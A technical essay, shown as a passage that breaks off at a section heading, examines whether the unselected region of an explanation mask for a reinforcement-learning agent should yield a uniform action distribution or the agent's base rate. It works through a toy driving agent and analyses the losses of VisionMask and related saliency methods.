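# Sufficiency and Necessity Tests for Explanation Masks: Should the Unselected Region Give a Uniform Action Distribution?

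## Explanation masks and the two tests applied to them

An explanation mask marks the part of a model's input that accounts for its output. For an agent that acts on images, such as a program that plays a video game from the screen or steers a simulated car from camera frames, the mask is a grid of numbers the same size as the image. The numbers are high where the pixels mattered to the agent's action and low elsewhere.

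Researchers test such a mask in two ways. They show the agent only the marked part of the image, and if it takes the same action as before, the marked part is *sufficient*. They also show it everything except the marked part, to find out whether that part was *necessary*. Most researchers roughly agree on what counts as passing the sufficiency test. Necessity is harder to judge because it isn't obvious what an agent should do without the relevant part of its input. It might give every action the same probability, return to its average behavior, or just do something different from before, and a mask can pass under one of these standards but fail under another.

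### From image classifiers to agents

Explanation masks developed from saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that influenced an image classifier (a network that assigns a picture to a class such as "robin"). In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

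For a linear classifier, though, the derivative is just the classifier's weights, which are the same for every image and so can't explain any particular one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, raised this problem and proposed deleting regions of the image instead. In their "deletion game", they search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, and in their "preservation game", for the smallest region that keeps the score up when the rest is removed. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, called the results the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. The two can differ a good deal. In their example, a classifier was over 90% confident of "seal" from a small region containing one seal's face, but destroying the classification meant covering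 a much larger area because the picture held other evidence of seals. They wanted one mask to meet both criteria, and they trained a second network, an *explainer*, to produce it in one pass.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, extended saliency maps to agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, when very little work had tried to explain such agents. Their method blurs a small patch of the frame, measures how much the agent's output changes, and repeats this across the frame. In Pong, it showed that the agent depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle, and not on the ball, while lining up its winning shot, which watching the agent play had not revealed. Others took up the approach, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 32 works that explain single actions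 with saliency maps, ten of which perturb the image in this way.

A well-trained classifier usually gives close to zero probability to all labels except one, but Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that an agent's second-best action may be nearly as probable as its first. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) add in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that some agents' outputs combine how good the present situation is with how good each action would be in it. So for an agent it matters a lot whether a test uses only the top action or the whole set of probabilities.

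### Policies and masked inputs

A *policy* is the function an agent uses to turn an input, called the *state* and written s, into probabilities over its possible actions. Here the state is an image and the actions are discrete, meaning the agent chooses from a finite list of K actions, such as the buttons on a controller. A neural network typically computes one raw score per action (a *logit*), then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These K numbers are the *action distribution* for that state. The argument over uniform outputs only makes sense for policies that return probabilities, not for deterministic policies, which map each state to a single action.

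A *mask* m assigns each pixel a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means selected as part of the explanation. Inverting it gives 1 − m, which marks the *complement*, the unselected region. Since a network needs a full-sized image, nobody can simply cut the unselected pixels out. Something has to take their place, and that something is the *fill value* r: black, an average colour, a blurred copy of the image or a plain background, for instance. The masked input is

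s_m = s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m)

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Swapping m and 1 − m gives the complement input:

s_c = s ⊙ (1 − m) + r ⊙ m

If a pixel has brightness 200, the fill value is 50 and the mask value is 0.9, the pixel's brightness in the masked input is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185, close to the original. In the complement input it is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 50 = 65, close to the fill. Dabkowski and Gal used this formula for classifiers. Zuo and colleagues use it for agents in VisionMask, which trains the mask until the complement input gives a nearly uniform action distribution.

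Intermediate mask values make it hard to tell whether a pixel is inside or outside the explanation. At 0.5, the pixel comes out at 125 in both inputs, so both contain a half-faded copy of the same evidence. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) rounds the mask after training, setting every value above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each value as a probability and draws a 0 or a 1 from it.

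### A toy agent

The tests can be worked out by hand for a small invented agent that drives a car and has four actions: accelerate, brake, left and right. Its input has three patches, one each for a car ahead, a warning sign and scenery. If the car or the sign is visible, the agent gives brake a probability of 0.91 and each other action 0.03. If neither is visible, it gives accelerate 0.7 and each other action 0.1. Scenery has no effect on these probabilities. An obstacle is present in 20% of states, and in those states the car and the sign appear together. In this example, a hidden patch looks like empty road to the agent.

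The table lists the agent's output for every set of patches that a mask could select in an obstacle state.

| Patches visible | Accelerate | Brake | Left | Right | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, sign, scenery (full input) | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Car, sign | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Car, scenery | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Sign, scenery | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
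| Car | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Sign | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Scenery | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |

The output on a mask's complement is in the same table, in the row for the patches that the mask leaves out.

This agent also shows why it isn't enough to perturb one patch at a time, as Greydanus and colleagues did. Hide the car, and the sign still produces brake at 0.91. Hide the sign, and the car does the same. Neither change moves the output at all, so the saliency map for an obstacle state is blank, even though the car and the sign are the only things the agent ever responds to. Zuo and colleagues make the general version of this complaint, that maps built from local perturbations miss the joint effect of several features. When they used such maps as masks on *Super Mario Bros.* frames, the agent kept its original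 action in only 16.9% of test states. (In fairness, Greydanus and colleagues designed their maps for people to look at, and never meant them to work as masks.)

### Sufficiency

A region is sufficient if it alone leads the agent to the same decision as the full input. Six of the eight masks in the table qualify. One of them selects the whole input and so explains nothing, which is why methods also reward small masks. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. An input can have more than one minimal set, and the input here has two, the car alone and the sign alone.

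*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a simple way to find a minimal sufficient mask: start with all the features, try dropping each in turn, and restore a feature only if the rest are not sufficient without it. On the toy agent, the result depends on the order. If the procedure tries the car first, it drops the car because the sign is still sufficient, and the final mask contains only the sign. Trying the sign first leaves only the car. Someone who saw only one of these masks could easily conclude that the agent ignores the other patch.

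"Same decision" also needs a precise definition. VisionMask's accuracy score only checks that the agent's action is the same on the masked and the full input. For models with numerical outputs, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) instead requires the output on the selected features, averaged over many random fillings of the rest, to be within a tolerance ε of the original output. If an agent's probability of braking fell from 0.91 to 0.40, with 0.20 on each of the other actions, its top action would stay the same even though its action distribution had changed a great deal.

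*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives the strictest version, in which a set of features is a sufficient reason only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. In an obstacle state, the car alone meets this standard because the agent brakes whatever the other two patches contain.

The strict and single-filling versions give different results on a clear road. With empty road as the filling, every mask preserves "accelerate" at 0.7, including the mask that selects nothing. But a different filling could put a car into the car patch, which would make the agent brake. To guarantee "accelerate", a mask has to select both the car patch and the sign patch, because the agent's choice depends on neither containing an obstacle. Four in five states have a clear road, so with the single filling, an explainer that found nothing could still get a very good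 sufficiency score averaged over all states.

### Several meanings of "necessary"

In ordinary logic, x is necessary for y if y never occurs without x. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, argue that explainable AI has used "necessity" and "sufficiency" inconsistently, and offer measures that allow for degrees of each. The sufficiency of a factor is the share of cases with the factor that have the outcome. Its necessity is the share of cases with the outcome that have the factor. In the table, if all eight rows are equally likely, the factor is "the car is visible" and the outcome is braking, then the factor's sufficiency is 1, because the agent brakes in all four rows where the car is visible. Its necessity is 2/3, because the car is visible in four of the six rows where the agent brakes. The factor "the car or the sign is visible"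 has a necessity of 1, because at least one of them is visible in every row where the agent brakes.

Most work on masks instead defines necessity as a condition on what the agent does when it receives the complement input. Ma and colleagues count a region as necessary if removing it changes the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* describes necessity informally as removal that leaves the output "uninformative", but its formal definition requires the output to be close to the model's average prediction over a reference distribution. Zuo and colleagues say the output should be as close to uniform as possible. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* instead compares whole regions of inputs. Inputs inside a region A should mostly produce outputs in a set B, and inputs outside A should mostly produce outputs outside B.

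These conditions are not equivalent. An agent that switches from braking to confident acceleration has changed its decision, but its action distribution is far from uniform.

### Measuring how spread out an output is

To say how close an output is to uniform takes a measure of spread. The usual one is *entropy*, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, brought into the study of information. For an action distribution p with probabilities p₁ to p_K, it is

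H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

with the result in bits. The toy agent's braking output has an entropy of 0.91 × 0.136 + 3 × 0.03 × 5.06 ≈ 0.58 bits. That is low, because one action takes nearly all the probability.

The *uniform distribution* gives each of K actions the probability 1/K. It alone has the maximum entropy, log₂ K, which is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits for four actions and about 2.58 bits for six. An entropy of 2 bits therefore means that the distribution is uniform if the agent has four actions, but not if it has six. Entropy also doesn't depend on which actions are likely. With four actions, a distribution that gives braking a probability of 0.91 and the other actions 0.03 each has the same entropy as one that gives accelerating 0.91 and the others 0.03 each, even though only braking stops the car.

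Comparing two particular distributions calls for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. If p is the braking output and u is the uniform distribution, D(p‖u) = 0.91 × log₂(0.91/0.25) + 3 × 0.03 × log₂(0.03/0.25) ≈ 1.42 bits. Reversing the order gives D(u‖p) ≈ 1.83 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

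The figure of 1.42 is also what remains when the entropy of the braking output, 0.58, comes off the maximum of 2. This holds for every distribution over K actions:

D(p‖u) = log₂ K − H(p)

Since log₂ K is fixed for a given agent, training a mask to raise the entropy of the agent's output on the complement is the same as training it to bring that output closer to uniform.

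## The view that the unselected region should give a uniform action distribution

Zuo and colleagues think a good mask should leave behind nothing that helps the agent choose. When an agent can see only irrelevant features, they write, "the resulting action distribution should be as uniform as possible". If the agent still prefers one action when it sees only the complement, then something in the complement must favour that action, and the mask has missed part of the explanation. (This assumes that the agent has no preference before it sees anything.)

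The toy driving agent shows what the uniformity requirement adds to sufficiency. A mask that selects only the car is sufficient for braking, but its complement contains the warning sign. Given only the complement, the agent still brakes with probability 0.91, which is far from uniform. Training the mask towards a uniform output on the complement favours including the sign as well.

The requirement is also easy to implement. Entropy depends only on the agent's output, so nobody has to label the important pixels or record how the agent usually behaves. Since entropy changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities, gradient descent can train a mask to raise it.

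### Earlier uses with image classifiers

The idea came from work on image classifiers. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, first tried training masks to make the classifier wrong about the complement. The masks they got exploited quirks of the classifier and did not cover the object. It doesn't take much to make a classifier wrong, since hiding part of a dog may be enough for it to name a different breed. So they trained the masks to maximize this score instead:

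entropy of the output on the complement − λ × (sum of the mask values)

Confidently predicting the wrong breed now scores badly, because that breed's probability would have to fall too. The second part, weighted by λ, penalizes large masks so that selecting the whole image isn't the best solution.

Their aim, unlike VisionMask's, was to find all the evidence that *any* classifier could use. They illustrated this with images made of two identical copies side by side. One classifier might use only the left copy and another only the right, but their mask should cover both. They therefore kept training the classifier on complement images as the mask changed, so that it learned to use whatever evidence remained. The masks mislocated the object in 53.5% of test images when the classifier was fixed, compared with 36.1% when it kept training.

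In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) compared two objectives for the complement, raising the entropy of the output and only lowering the probability of the correct class. They combined each with a sufficiency objective. With a fixed classifier, raising entropy gave a lower localization error (35.7% against 38.0%) and masks about three times as large (average value 0.355 against 0.116). Lowering the probability of one class apparently took only a small mask, which left much of the object uncovered. With a changing classifier, the gap in error almost disappeared (33.4% against 33.8%).

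This is decent evidence for entropy over the simpler objective, but it has two limits. Phang and colleagues scored the masks against hand-drawn boxes around objects, and a classifier may use only part of an object, or things outside it. They also found that with a fixed classifier, either complement objective did very badly without the sufficiency objective. VisionMask explains a fixed agent, so its entropy term probably wouldn't work alone either.

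### The Explainer's loss

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) built the method that VisionMask most resembles. Their second network, the Explainer, takes an image and returns one mask for each of the classifier's classes. In training, the method merges the masks for the image's correct labels, such as "person" and "car", into a single *target mask* m by taking the largest value at each pixel. It merges all the other masks into a non-target mask n. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, then processes two versions of the image, one with everything outside m blacked out and one with everything inside m blacked out.

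The Explainer learns by minimizing a loss with four terms, where the λs set how much each of the last three counts:

L = L_c + λ_e L_e + λ_a L_a + λ_tv L_tv

- The classification loss L_c is low when the classifier gets the labels right from the target region alone. This is the sufficiency test turned into a loss.
- The negative-entropy loss is L_e = (1/C) Σ p̃_c log p̃_c, where C is the number of classes and p̃_c is the probability of class c on the complement of the target mask. Stalder and colleagues want the complement to hold no "discriminative visual cue", and so they want these probabilities to be as uniform as possible.
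- The area loss L_a grows with the average values of m and n. It also penalizes the mask of any class present in the image if its size falls outside a permitted range. Without this loss, a target mask of all ones would be ideal, since it would show the classifier the whole image and leave the complement empty.
- The smoothness loss L_tv adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages speckled masks.

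Stalder and colleagues train the Explainer on the correct labels rather than the classifier's own predictions. They accept this because they assume the classifier performs very well on the training images. An agent's states have no correct labels, so VisionMask uses the action the agent chose.

### Sigmoid or softmax outputs

Minimizing Σ p log p leads to a uniform distribution only if the probabilities have to add up to 1, which a softmax guarantees. But Stalder and colleagues worked with photographs that can have several labels at once. Classifiers for such images usually apply a *sigmoid*, which turns each score separately into a probability between 0 and 1, so "person" and "car" can both get 0.9.

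Stalder and colleagues don't state which function their entropy term uses. Their notation suggests sigmoids, because they write the classifier's output the same way in the entropy term and the classification loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They also mention using softmax "instead of the sigmoid" in one evaluation, as if it were an exception.

With sigmoids, the term has a different target because each p log p can reach its minimum independently of the others. Its derivative, using natural logarithms, is ln p + 1, which is zero at p = 1/e, or about 0.37. VOC-2007, one of the datasets used, has 20 classes, so a softmax version of the term would be minimized at 0.05 per class and a sigmoid version at 0.37. Both outputs would be uniform, but giving each of 20 classes a probability of 0.37 implies that the picture contains about seven of them. And the most uncertain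 answer to a yes-or-no question is 0.5, not 0.37.

The sigmoid version can also penalize a correct answer. If the complement is bare grass and the classifier rightly gives each of the 20 classes a probability of 0.01, p ln p is about −0.05 for each class. This is far from the minimum of −0.37, so training would change the mask to make absent objects look more likely. A softmax would turn the same equal scores into probabilities of 0.05 each, the best possible result.

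How much this affected the Explainer depends on its classifiers. Stalder and colleagues report that a completely black image gets relatively high scores for all classes, so the sigmoid target may have been achievable. The softmax target may have been achievable too. When they covered images of cats with the masks for four other classes, which ought to hide nearly everything, the average softmax probability of "cat" fell from 72.8% to around 6%, close to the 5% that a uniform distribution would give.

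### How VisionMask trains its masks

VisionMask always applies a softmax to the agent's outputs, which removes the ambiguity. Its training goes as follows.

1. Zuo and colleagues run the trained agent and record pairs of states and chosen actions. For *Super Mario Bros.* they used 7,754 pairs for training.
2. The explainer, built like a network that outlines objects in images, takes a state and returns K masks, one for each action.
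3. The method makes a masked input and a complement input from each mask. The Mario agent has seven actions, so each state produces 14 altered inputs.
4. The agent, whose weights stay fixed, processes every altered input and returns K logits for each.
5. The method computes a loss from these outputs and the masks, and the gradient passes back through the agent to the explainer, whose weights then change.

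The method makes one mask per action because Zuo and colleagues want to explain why the agent took one action rather than another. They argue that a state usually contains features that favour several actions, and that the agent takes the action with the strongest support or the highest reward. The mask for any other action should therefore select features that lead the agent away from its actual choice.

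The loss has two parts that compare actions, plus an entropy term and an area term:

L = L_pos + L_neg + λ_ne L_ne + λ_area L_area

Let a be the chosen action, and let z_ij be the agent's logit for action j when it sees the state through mask i. The first part is

L_pos = −(1/K) log [ exp(z_aa) / Σ_j exp(z_aj) ]

The fraction is the probability of the chosen action when the agent sees only what that action's own mask selects. L_pos is low when this probability is high, so it plays the same role as the Explainer's classification loss. The second part is

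L_neg = −(1/K) log [ exp(z_aa) / Σ_i exp(z_ia) ]

Here the sum runs over masks instead of actions. L_neg is low when the chosen action's logit is much higher with its own mask than with any other mask.

The toy agent brakes in an obstacle state. Suppose the brake mask selects the car and the sign, the other three masks select nothing, and each logit is the natural logarithm of the action's probability. The probability of braking is 0.91 with the brake mask and 0.10 with each empty mask, so the fraction in L_neg is 0.91 / (0.91 + 3 × 0.10) ≈ 0.75. If all four masks selected the car and the sign, the fraction would be 0.91 / (4 × 0.91) = 0.25. L_neg therefore trains the masks for accelerate, left and right to leave out the evidence for braking.

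(L_neg has an oddity of its own. Adding the same constant to all of an agent's logits for one input doesn't change its probabilities, but it does change L_neg, because L_neg compares logits from different inputs.)

The entropy term covers the complements:

L_ne = (1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j p̃_ij log p̃_ij

where p̃_ij is the probability of action j when the agent sees the complement of mask i.

The area term is

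L_area = (1/K) Σ_k | average value of m_k − a_max |

where a_max is a target size, for which Zuo and colleagues prefer 0.1, or a tenth of the image. As with the Explainer, this term is there to prevent masks of all ones. Such a mask would cost 0.9.

The absolute value in the formula also penalizes small masks, which their explanation doesn't mention. They say they wanted to limit only the maximum size, so that the masks for actions the agent didn't choose could be all zeros if necessary. But a mask of all zeros gets a penalty of 0.1, while a mask that selects a tenth of the image gets none. If the code follows the formula, the penalty pushes every mask toward selecting something, even when there is nothing to select.

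### What the entropy term rewards

The sum Σ p_j log p_j is minus the entropy, and the entropy is log K − D(p‖u), where u is the uniform distribution. So for each complement

Σ p_j log p_j = D(p‖u) − log K

Applying this to all K complements gives

L_ne = (1/K²) Σ_i D(p̃_i‖u) − (log K)/K

The second part is a constant, so the mask can affect only the first, which is zero when every output is uniform and positive otherwise. The term therefore pulls every output towards the uniform distribution, regardless of what the agent usually does or which action it chose.

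A particular agent may be unable to produce a uniform action distribution under any mask. If each patch is either fully visible or fully hidden, the toy agent has only two possible outputs, with entropies of 0.58 bits when the car or the sign is visible and 1.36 bits when neither is. A uniform distribution would have 2 bits, so no such mask passes a strict test of uniformity. The uniformity term still ranks masks sensibly here, because the complement of a brake mask that selects both the car and the sign gives an output of 1.36 bits, compared with 0.58 bits if the mask selects only one of them.

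The ranking can go wrong with intermediate mask values, which VisionMask allows. If the sign is hidden and the car is half faded, the agent might give accelerate and brake 0.4 each and the other two actions 0.1 each. That output has an entropy of 1.72 bits, higher than the 1.36 bits from hiding the car completely, so the entropy term would favour a mask that leaves a faint car in the complement. A spread-out output can come from balanced evidence for different actions as well as from a lack of evidence.

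The term also weakens when the agent is very sure of its action. In natural logarithms, the derivative of Σ p log p with respect to the logit z_j is p_j (ln p_j + H), where H is the entropy of the whole output. If a complement gives brake a probability of 0.91 and splits the rest equally among the other three actions, the derivative for brake is about 0.28. If it gives brake 0.999, the derivative is about 0.008, which is about 35 times smaller even though the complement reveals the decision more completely.

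### A conflict among the complements

Zuo and colleagues argue for a uniform output in terms of the chosen action's mask and its complement, but their formula covers the complements of all K masks. For the Mario agent, six of the seven masks belong to actions that the agent didn't choose. The paper doesn't discuss how this affects training, but the formulas imply a conflict.

In an obstacle state, L_neg trains the toy agent's accelerate mask to leave out the car and the sign, because they lead to braking. The mask's complement therefore contains both. Given that complement, the agent brakes with probability 0.91, which counts as a failure under L_ne. The accelerate mask would have to select the car and the sign to bring the output closer to uniform, but L_neg trains it to leave them out.

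The table gives the two terms, in bits, for two sets of masks. Lower values are better. In both sets, the brake mask selects the car and the sign.

| What the other three masks select | L_neg | L_ne |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| The car and the sign | 0.50 | −0.34 |

L_pos is the same in both rows. Ignoring the area term, the first row has the lower total loss when λ_ne is below about 2.7. Above that, the second row has the lower loss, but its four masks are identical, so they can't explain why the agent chose one action over another. At smaller weights, the entropy term still pushes the masks toward being identical.

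L_neg conflicts with one possible defense of the formula, which is that the mask for accelerate should mark everything that bears on accelerating, including the obstacle that is a reason not to accelerate. The complement of that mask should then have no influence on the decision, so requiring a uniform output would be reasonable. But L_neg penalizes the accelerate mask for selecting anything that makes the agent brake. The two terms therefore assume different purposes for the mask of an unchosen action, and each assumption would be coherent without the other.

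The conflict does limited damage to the chosen action's mask. In any one state, the terms for the other masks' complements depend only on those masks, so they can affect the chosen action's mask only through the explainer weights that all the masks share. Someone who only wants to know what led to the action taken may never notice a problem. The masks for the unchosen actions, which would help explain why the agent chose one action over another, are much less trustworthy.

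The Explainer avoids most of this, because its entropy term covers only the complement of the target mask. VisionMask could do the same by keeping only the part of the sum where i = a:

(1/K) Σ_j p̃_aj log p̃_aj

That would match the argument Zuo and colleagues make for the term, and it would leave L_neg to shape the other masks.

### Agents that estimate action values

The second difficulty is that some agents don't output probabilities. Four of the six agents in the VisionMask experiments learned with PPO, a training method for networks that output action probabilities. Zuo and colleagues trained the other two, for the shooting game *VizDoom* and the driving simulator *Highway-env*, with DQN. A DQN network outputs an *action value* for each action, an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action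 with the highest value. VisionMask's formulas are the same for these agents, so the softmax treats their action values as logits.

However, the result depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose an agent's values for four actions are 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. A softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21, with an entropy of 1.99 bits out of a possible 2. Now suppose the designer had multiplied every reward by 100 and the values had grown in proportion, to 200, 190, 180 and 170. The agent would take the same action, but the softmax would give it a probability above 0.9999, and the entropy would be below 0.001 bits.

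Both extremes are bad for training. With the small values, even the full frame gives a nearly uniform output, so almost any complement passes the test and L_ne can correct very little. With the large values, the outputs are so concentrated that the gradient of L_ne nearly vanishes.

The published scores suggest that the *Highway-env* agent's softmax output was nearly uniform even when it chose actions consistently. The agent has five actions, so a uniform output would give each of them 20%. When Zuo and colleagues gradually removed or restored pixels, the average probability of the chosen action stayed between 19.8% and 25.8% for every method they tested. Yet the agent's action was unchanged on 98.1% of the inputs that VisionMask had masked. For this agent, a nearly uniform output on the unselected region would therefore be poor evidence that the region was uninformative.

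Dividing the values by a constant before the softmax would make the output flatter or more peaked. But the agent's behaviour doesn't show which constant is right, because its action depends only on which value is highest.

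## The view that the unselected region should give the agent's average action distribution

On the rival view, an unselected region that holds no evidence should give the agent's *base rate*, which is its action distribution averaged over the states it meets. The case for a uniform output assumes that an agent without evidence has no preference among its actions, but many agents do have one. The toy driving agent, for example, meets a clear road in four states out of five and usually accelerates there, so someone guessing its next action without seeing the road would guess "accelerate".

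For the toy agent, the base rates are 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.566 for accelerating, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.262 for braking, and 0.086 each for left and right. The entropy of this distribution is 1.58 bits, compared with 2 bits for a uniform one.

### Definitions with a tolerance

Bharti and colleagues give this view an exact form in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. They start with a model f that returns a single number, such as the probability of braking, and a set S of selected features of an input x. The model's output on S alone is its average over random fillings of the other features, drawn from a reference distribution:

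f_S(x) = E[ f(x_S, X_C) ]

Here C is the complement of S, x_S stands for the actual values of the selected features, and X_C for the random values of the rest. If S is empty, every feature is random and the result is the baseline f_∅, the model's average output. With a tolerance ε and a measure of distance ρ, such as the absolute difference, the two definitions are:

- S is *ε-sufficient* if ρ(f(x), f_S(x)) ≤ ε
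- S is *ε-necessary* if ρ(f_C(x), f_∅) ≤ ε

Take the toy agent in an obstacle state, let f be the probability of braking, and average over the states that match whatever is visible. If the mask selects the car and the sign, only scenery remains. Scenery gives no hint of obstacles, so 20% of the matching states contain one, and the average is 0.262, exactly the baseline. If the mask selects only the car, the sign remains visible, every matching state contains an obstacle, and the average is 0.91. That is 0.648 away from the baseline, so the mask fails. (These averages differ from the outputs in the earlier table because a hidden patch there looked like empty road. Here its content is unknown.)

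For an agent with several actions, the same condition can apply to each action's probability, or a KL divergence can compare the whole distributions.

To find a set that meets both conditions, Bharti and colleagues minimize a weighted sum over all sets up to a chosen size:

α ρ(f(x), f_S(x)) + (1 − α) ρ(f_C(x), f_∅)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. By their Lemma 4.1, a best set that scores ε is (ε/α)-sufficient and (ε/(1 − α))-necessary. Both parts of the sum are nonnegative, so neither can exceed ε, and dividing by the weights gives the two bounds. With α = 0.5 and a score of 0.05, both outputs are within 0.1 of their targets. With α = 0.9 and the same score, the output from S is within 0.056 of the original, but the output from the complement could be 0.5 away from the baseline, which guarantees very little for a probability.

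### Why independence leads to the base rate

If the complement holds nothing the decision depends on, the action is independent of it:

p(a | c) = p(a) for every action a and every possible content c of the complement

The right-hand side is the base rate, p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s and p(s) is how often the agent is in that state. The base rate need not equal 1/K. A complement that is independent of the action gives a uniform distribution only if the base rate is uniform.

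If p(a | c) were 1/K for every c, then averaging over c would give p(a) = Σ p(c) × 1/K = 1/K. So if an agent's average action distribution isn't uniform, no choice of complement can make p(a | c) uniform in every state.

For some agents, the average action distribution is uniform, so the two targets are the same. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe an agent that walks clockwise around a grid of four squares. It spends a quarter of its time in each square and moves in a different direction from each, so its base rate is 0.25 for all four directions.

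Bharti and colleagues connect their definitions to independence in a corollary. It assumes that the hidden features are drawn from their true conditional distribution given the visible ones, and that the model perfectly predicts the average label, so f(X) = E[Y | X], where Y is the label. Averaging f over the hidden features then gives E[Y | X_S = x_S], the expected label given only the features in S. If S is necessary, the expected label given only the complement of S is therefore within ε/(1 − α) of E[Y], the expected label with no information about the input.

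The perfect-predictor assumption is strong for classifiers, because labels come from the world and a classifier only approximates them. It's much weaker for agents, though the paper doesn't discuss them. Let Y be 1 if the agent takes action a and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the agent draws its actions from its policy, π(a | s) is exactly the expected value of Y in state s. The assumption about hidden features is still hard to meet. For images, it requires a generative model that can fill in the hidden part realistically, and Bharti and colleagues list the resources such models need among their method's limitations.

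The corollary also applies to one input at a time, whereas independence has to hold for every content of the complement.

### Flat outputs that contain evidence

In a single state, a more uniform output can mean that the complement holds more evidence. Suppose the toy agent's scenery sometimes includes a school gate, and obstacles are present in 30% of states with a gate but still in 20% of states overall. The table compares three complements by their average action distributions, listed in the order accelerate, brake, left, right. Distances are KL divergences in bits.

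| What the complement reveals | Average action distribution | Entropy | Distance from uniform | Distance from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about obstacles | 0.566, 0.262, 0.086, 0.086 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
| A school gate | 0.499, 0.343, 0.079, 0.079 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| The warning sign | 0.03, 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

The complement that contains the sign fails both standards. But the complement with the gate has a higher entropy than the one that reveals nothing, so it scores better on a test of uniformity. The gate makes braking more likely, which flattens the distribution because braking was initially less likely than accelerating.

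The effect here is small. It would be much larger if the complement moved an agent with the same base rate all the way to 0.25 for each action. The probabilities of turning left and right would each nearly triple from 0.086, and accelerating would lose more than half its probability. Something in the complement must have made turning more likely than usual, and the output would be 0.46 bits from the base rate. The entropy term would still give this complement a perfect score.

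Beechey and colleagues work through a case like this in a grid of five squares. Their agent moves east from one square and north from the others. Averaged over the squares it visits, its probability of moving north is 6/7 and its probability of moving east is 1/7. If it learns only its y-coordinate, and this places it in one of the two starting squares, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy rises from 0.59 to 0.92 bits, even though the agent knows more about its position. In the starting square where north is the right move, this extra knowledge lowers the expected total reward from 6.83 to 6.5.

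### Outputs that are the same in every state

A defender of uniform outputs can reply that the requirement applies to all states together. If the agent's output on the complement is uniform in every state, nobody can learn anything about the state from it. This is true because the output never changes. Nobody could learn any more from an output that gave 0.7 to accelerating and 0.1 to each other action in every state.

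A short calculation separates the two things that a uniform target measures. Let q_c be the output on complement c, and let q̄ be the average of these outputs over all states. Then

average of D(q_c‖u) = average of D(q_c‖q̄) + D(q̄‖u)

The first term on the right is the *mutual information* between the complement and an action drawn from the output, the number of bits that one gives about the other. It is zero exactly when the output is the same in every state. The second term measures how far the average output is from uniform, which is unrelated to how much information the complement gives about the action.

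For the original toy agent, without the school gate, a mask that selects nothing leaves the whole state in the complement, and the total is 0.80 bits. Of this, 0.38 bits are information about the action and 0.42 bits are the distance between the base rate and the uniform distribution. A mask that always selects the car and the sign removes the 0.38 bits, but no mask can remove the 0.42 bits as long as each output is a true average over the matching states.

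This makes the reply stronger than it first seems. If a mask covers the same patches in every state, the second part is constant, so training for uniform outputs is equivalent to training for low information. But an explainer chooses a new mask for each state. It could leave the school gate in the complement in states that have one, and hide all the scenery in the others. Its average entropy would then be higher than that of an explainer that always hid the evidence.

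Training toward the base rate would remove this incentive. It would take little extra work, because Zuo and colleagues already record thousands of an agent's states to train VisionMask. Averaging the agent's outputs over those states gives the base rate b, and D(q_c‖b) could replace the entropy term in the loss.

But the base rate also has problems as a target. Two clues that point in opposite directions can cancel and leave the output at the base rate, so a match in one state doesn't prove that the complement contains no clues. The target also depends on which states go into the average. If obstacles were present in half of the toy agent's states, its base rate would be 0.365 for accelerating and 0.505 for braking, and the same policy would need a different output on the complement to match it. An ordinary network that receives a partly blank frame also won't necessarily return its average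 output. When hidden patches look like empty road, the toy agent accelerates with probability 0.7, which matches neither the uniform distribution nor its base rate.

### A classifier with a baseline of 0.64

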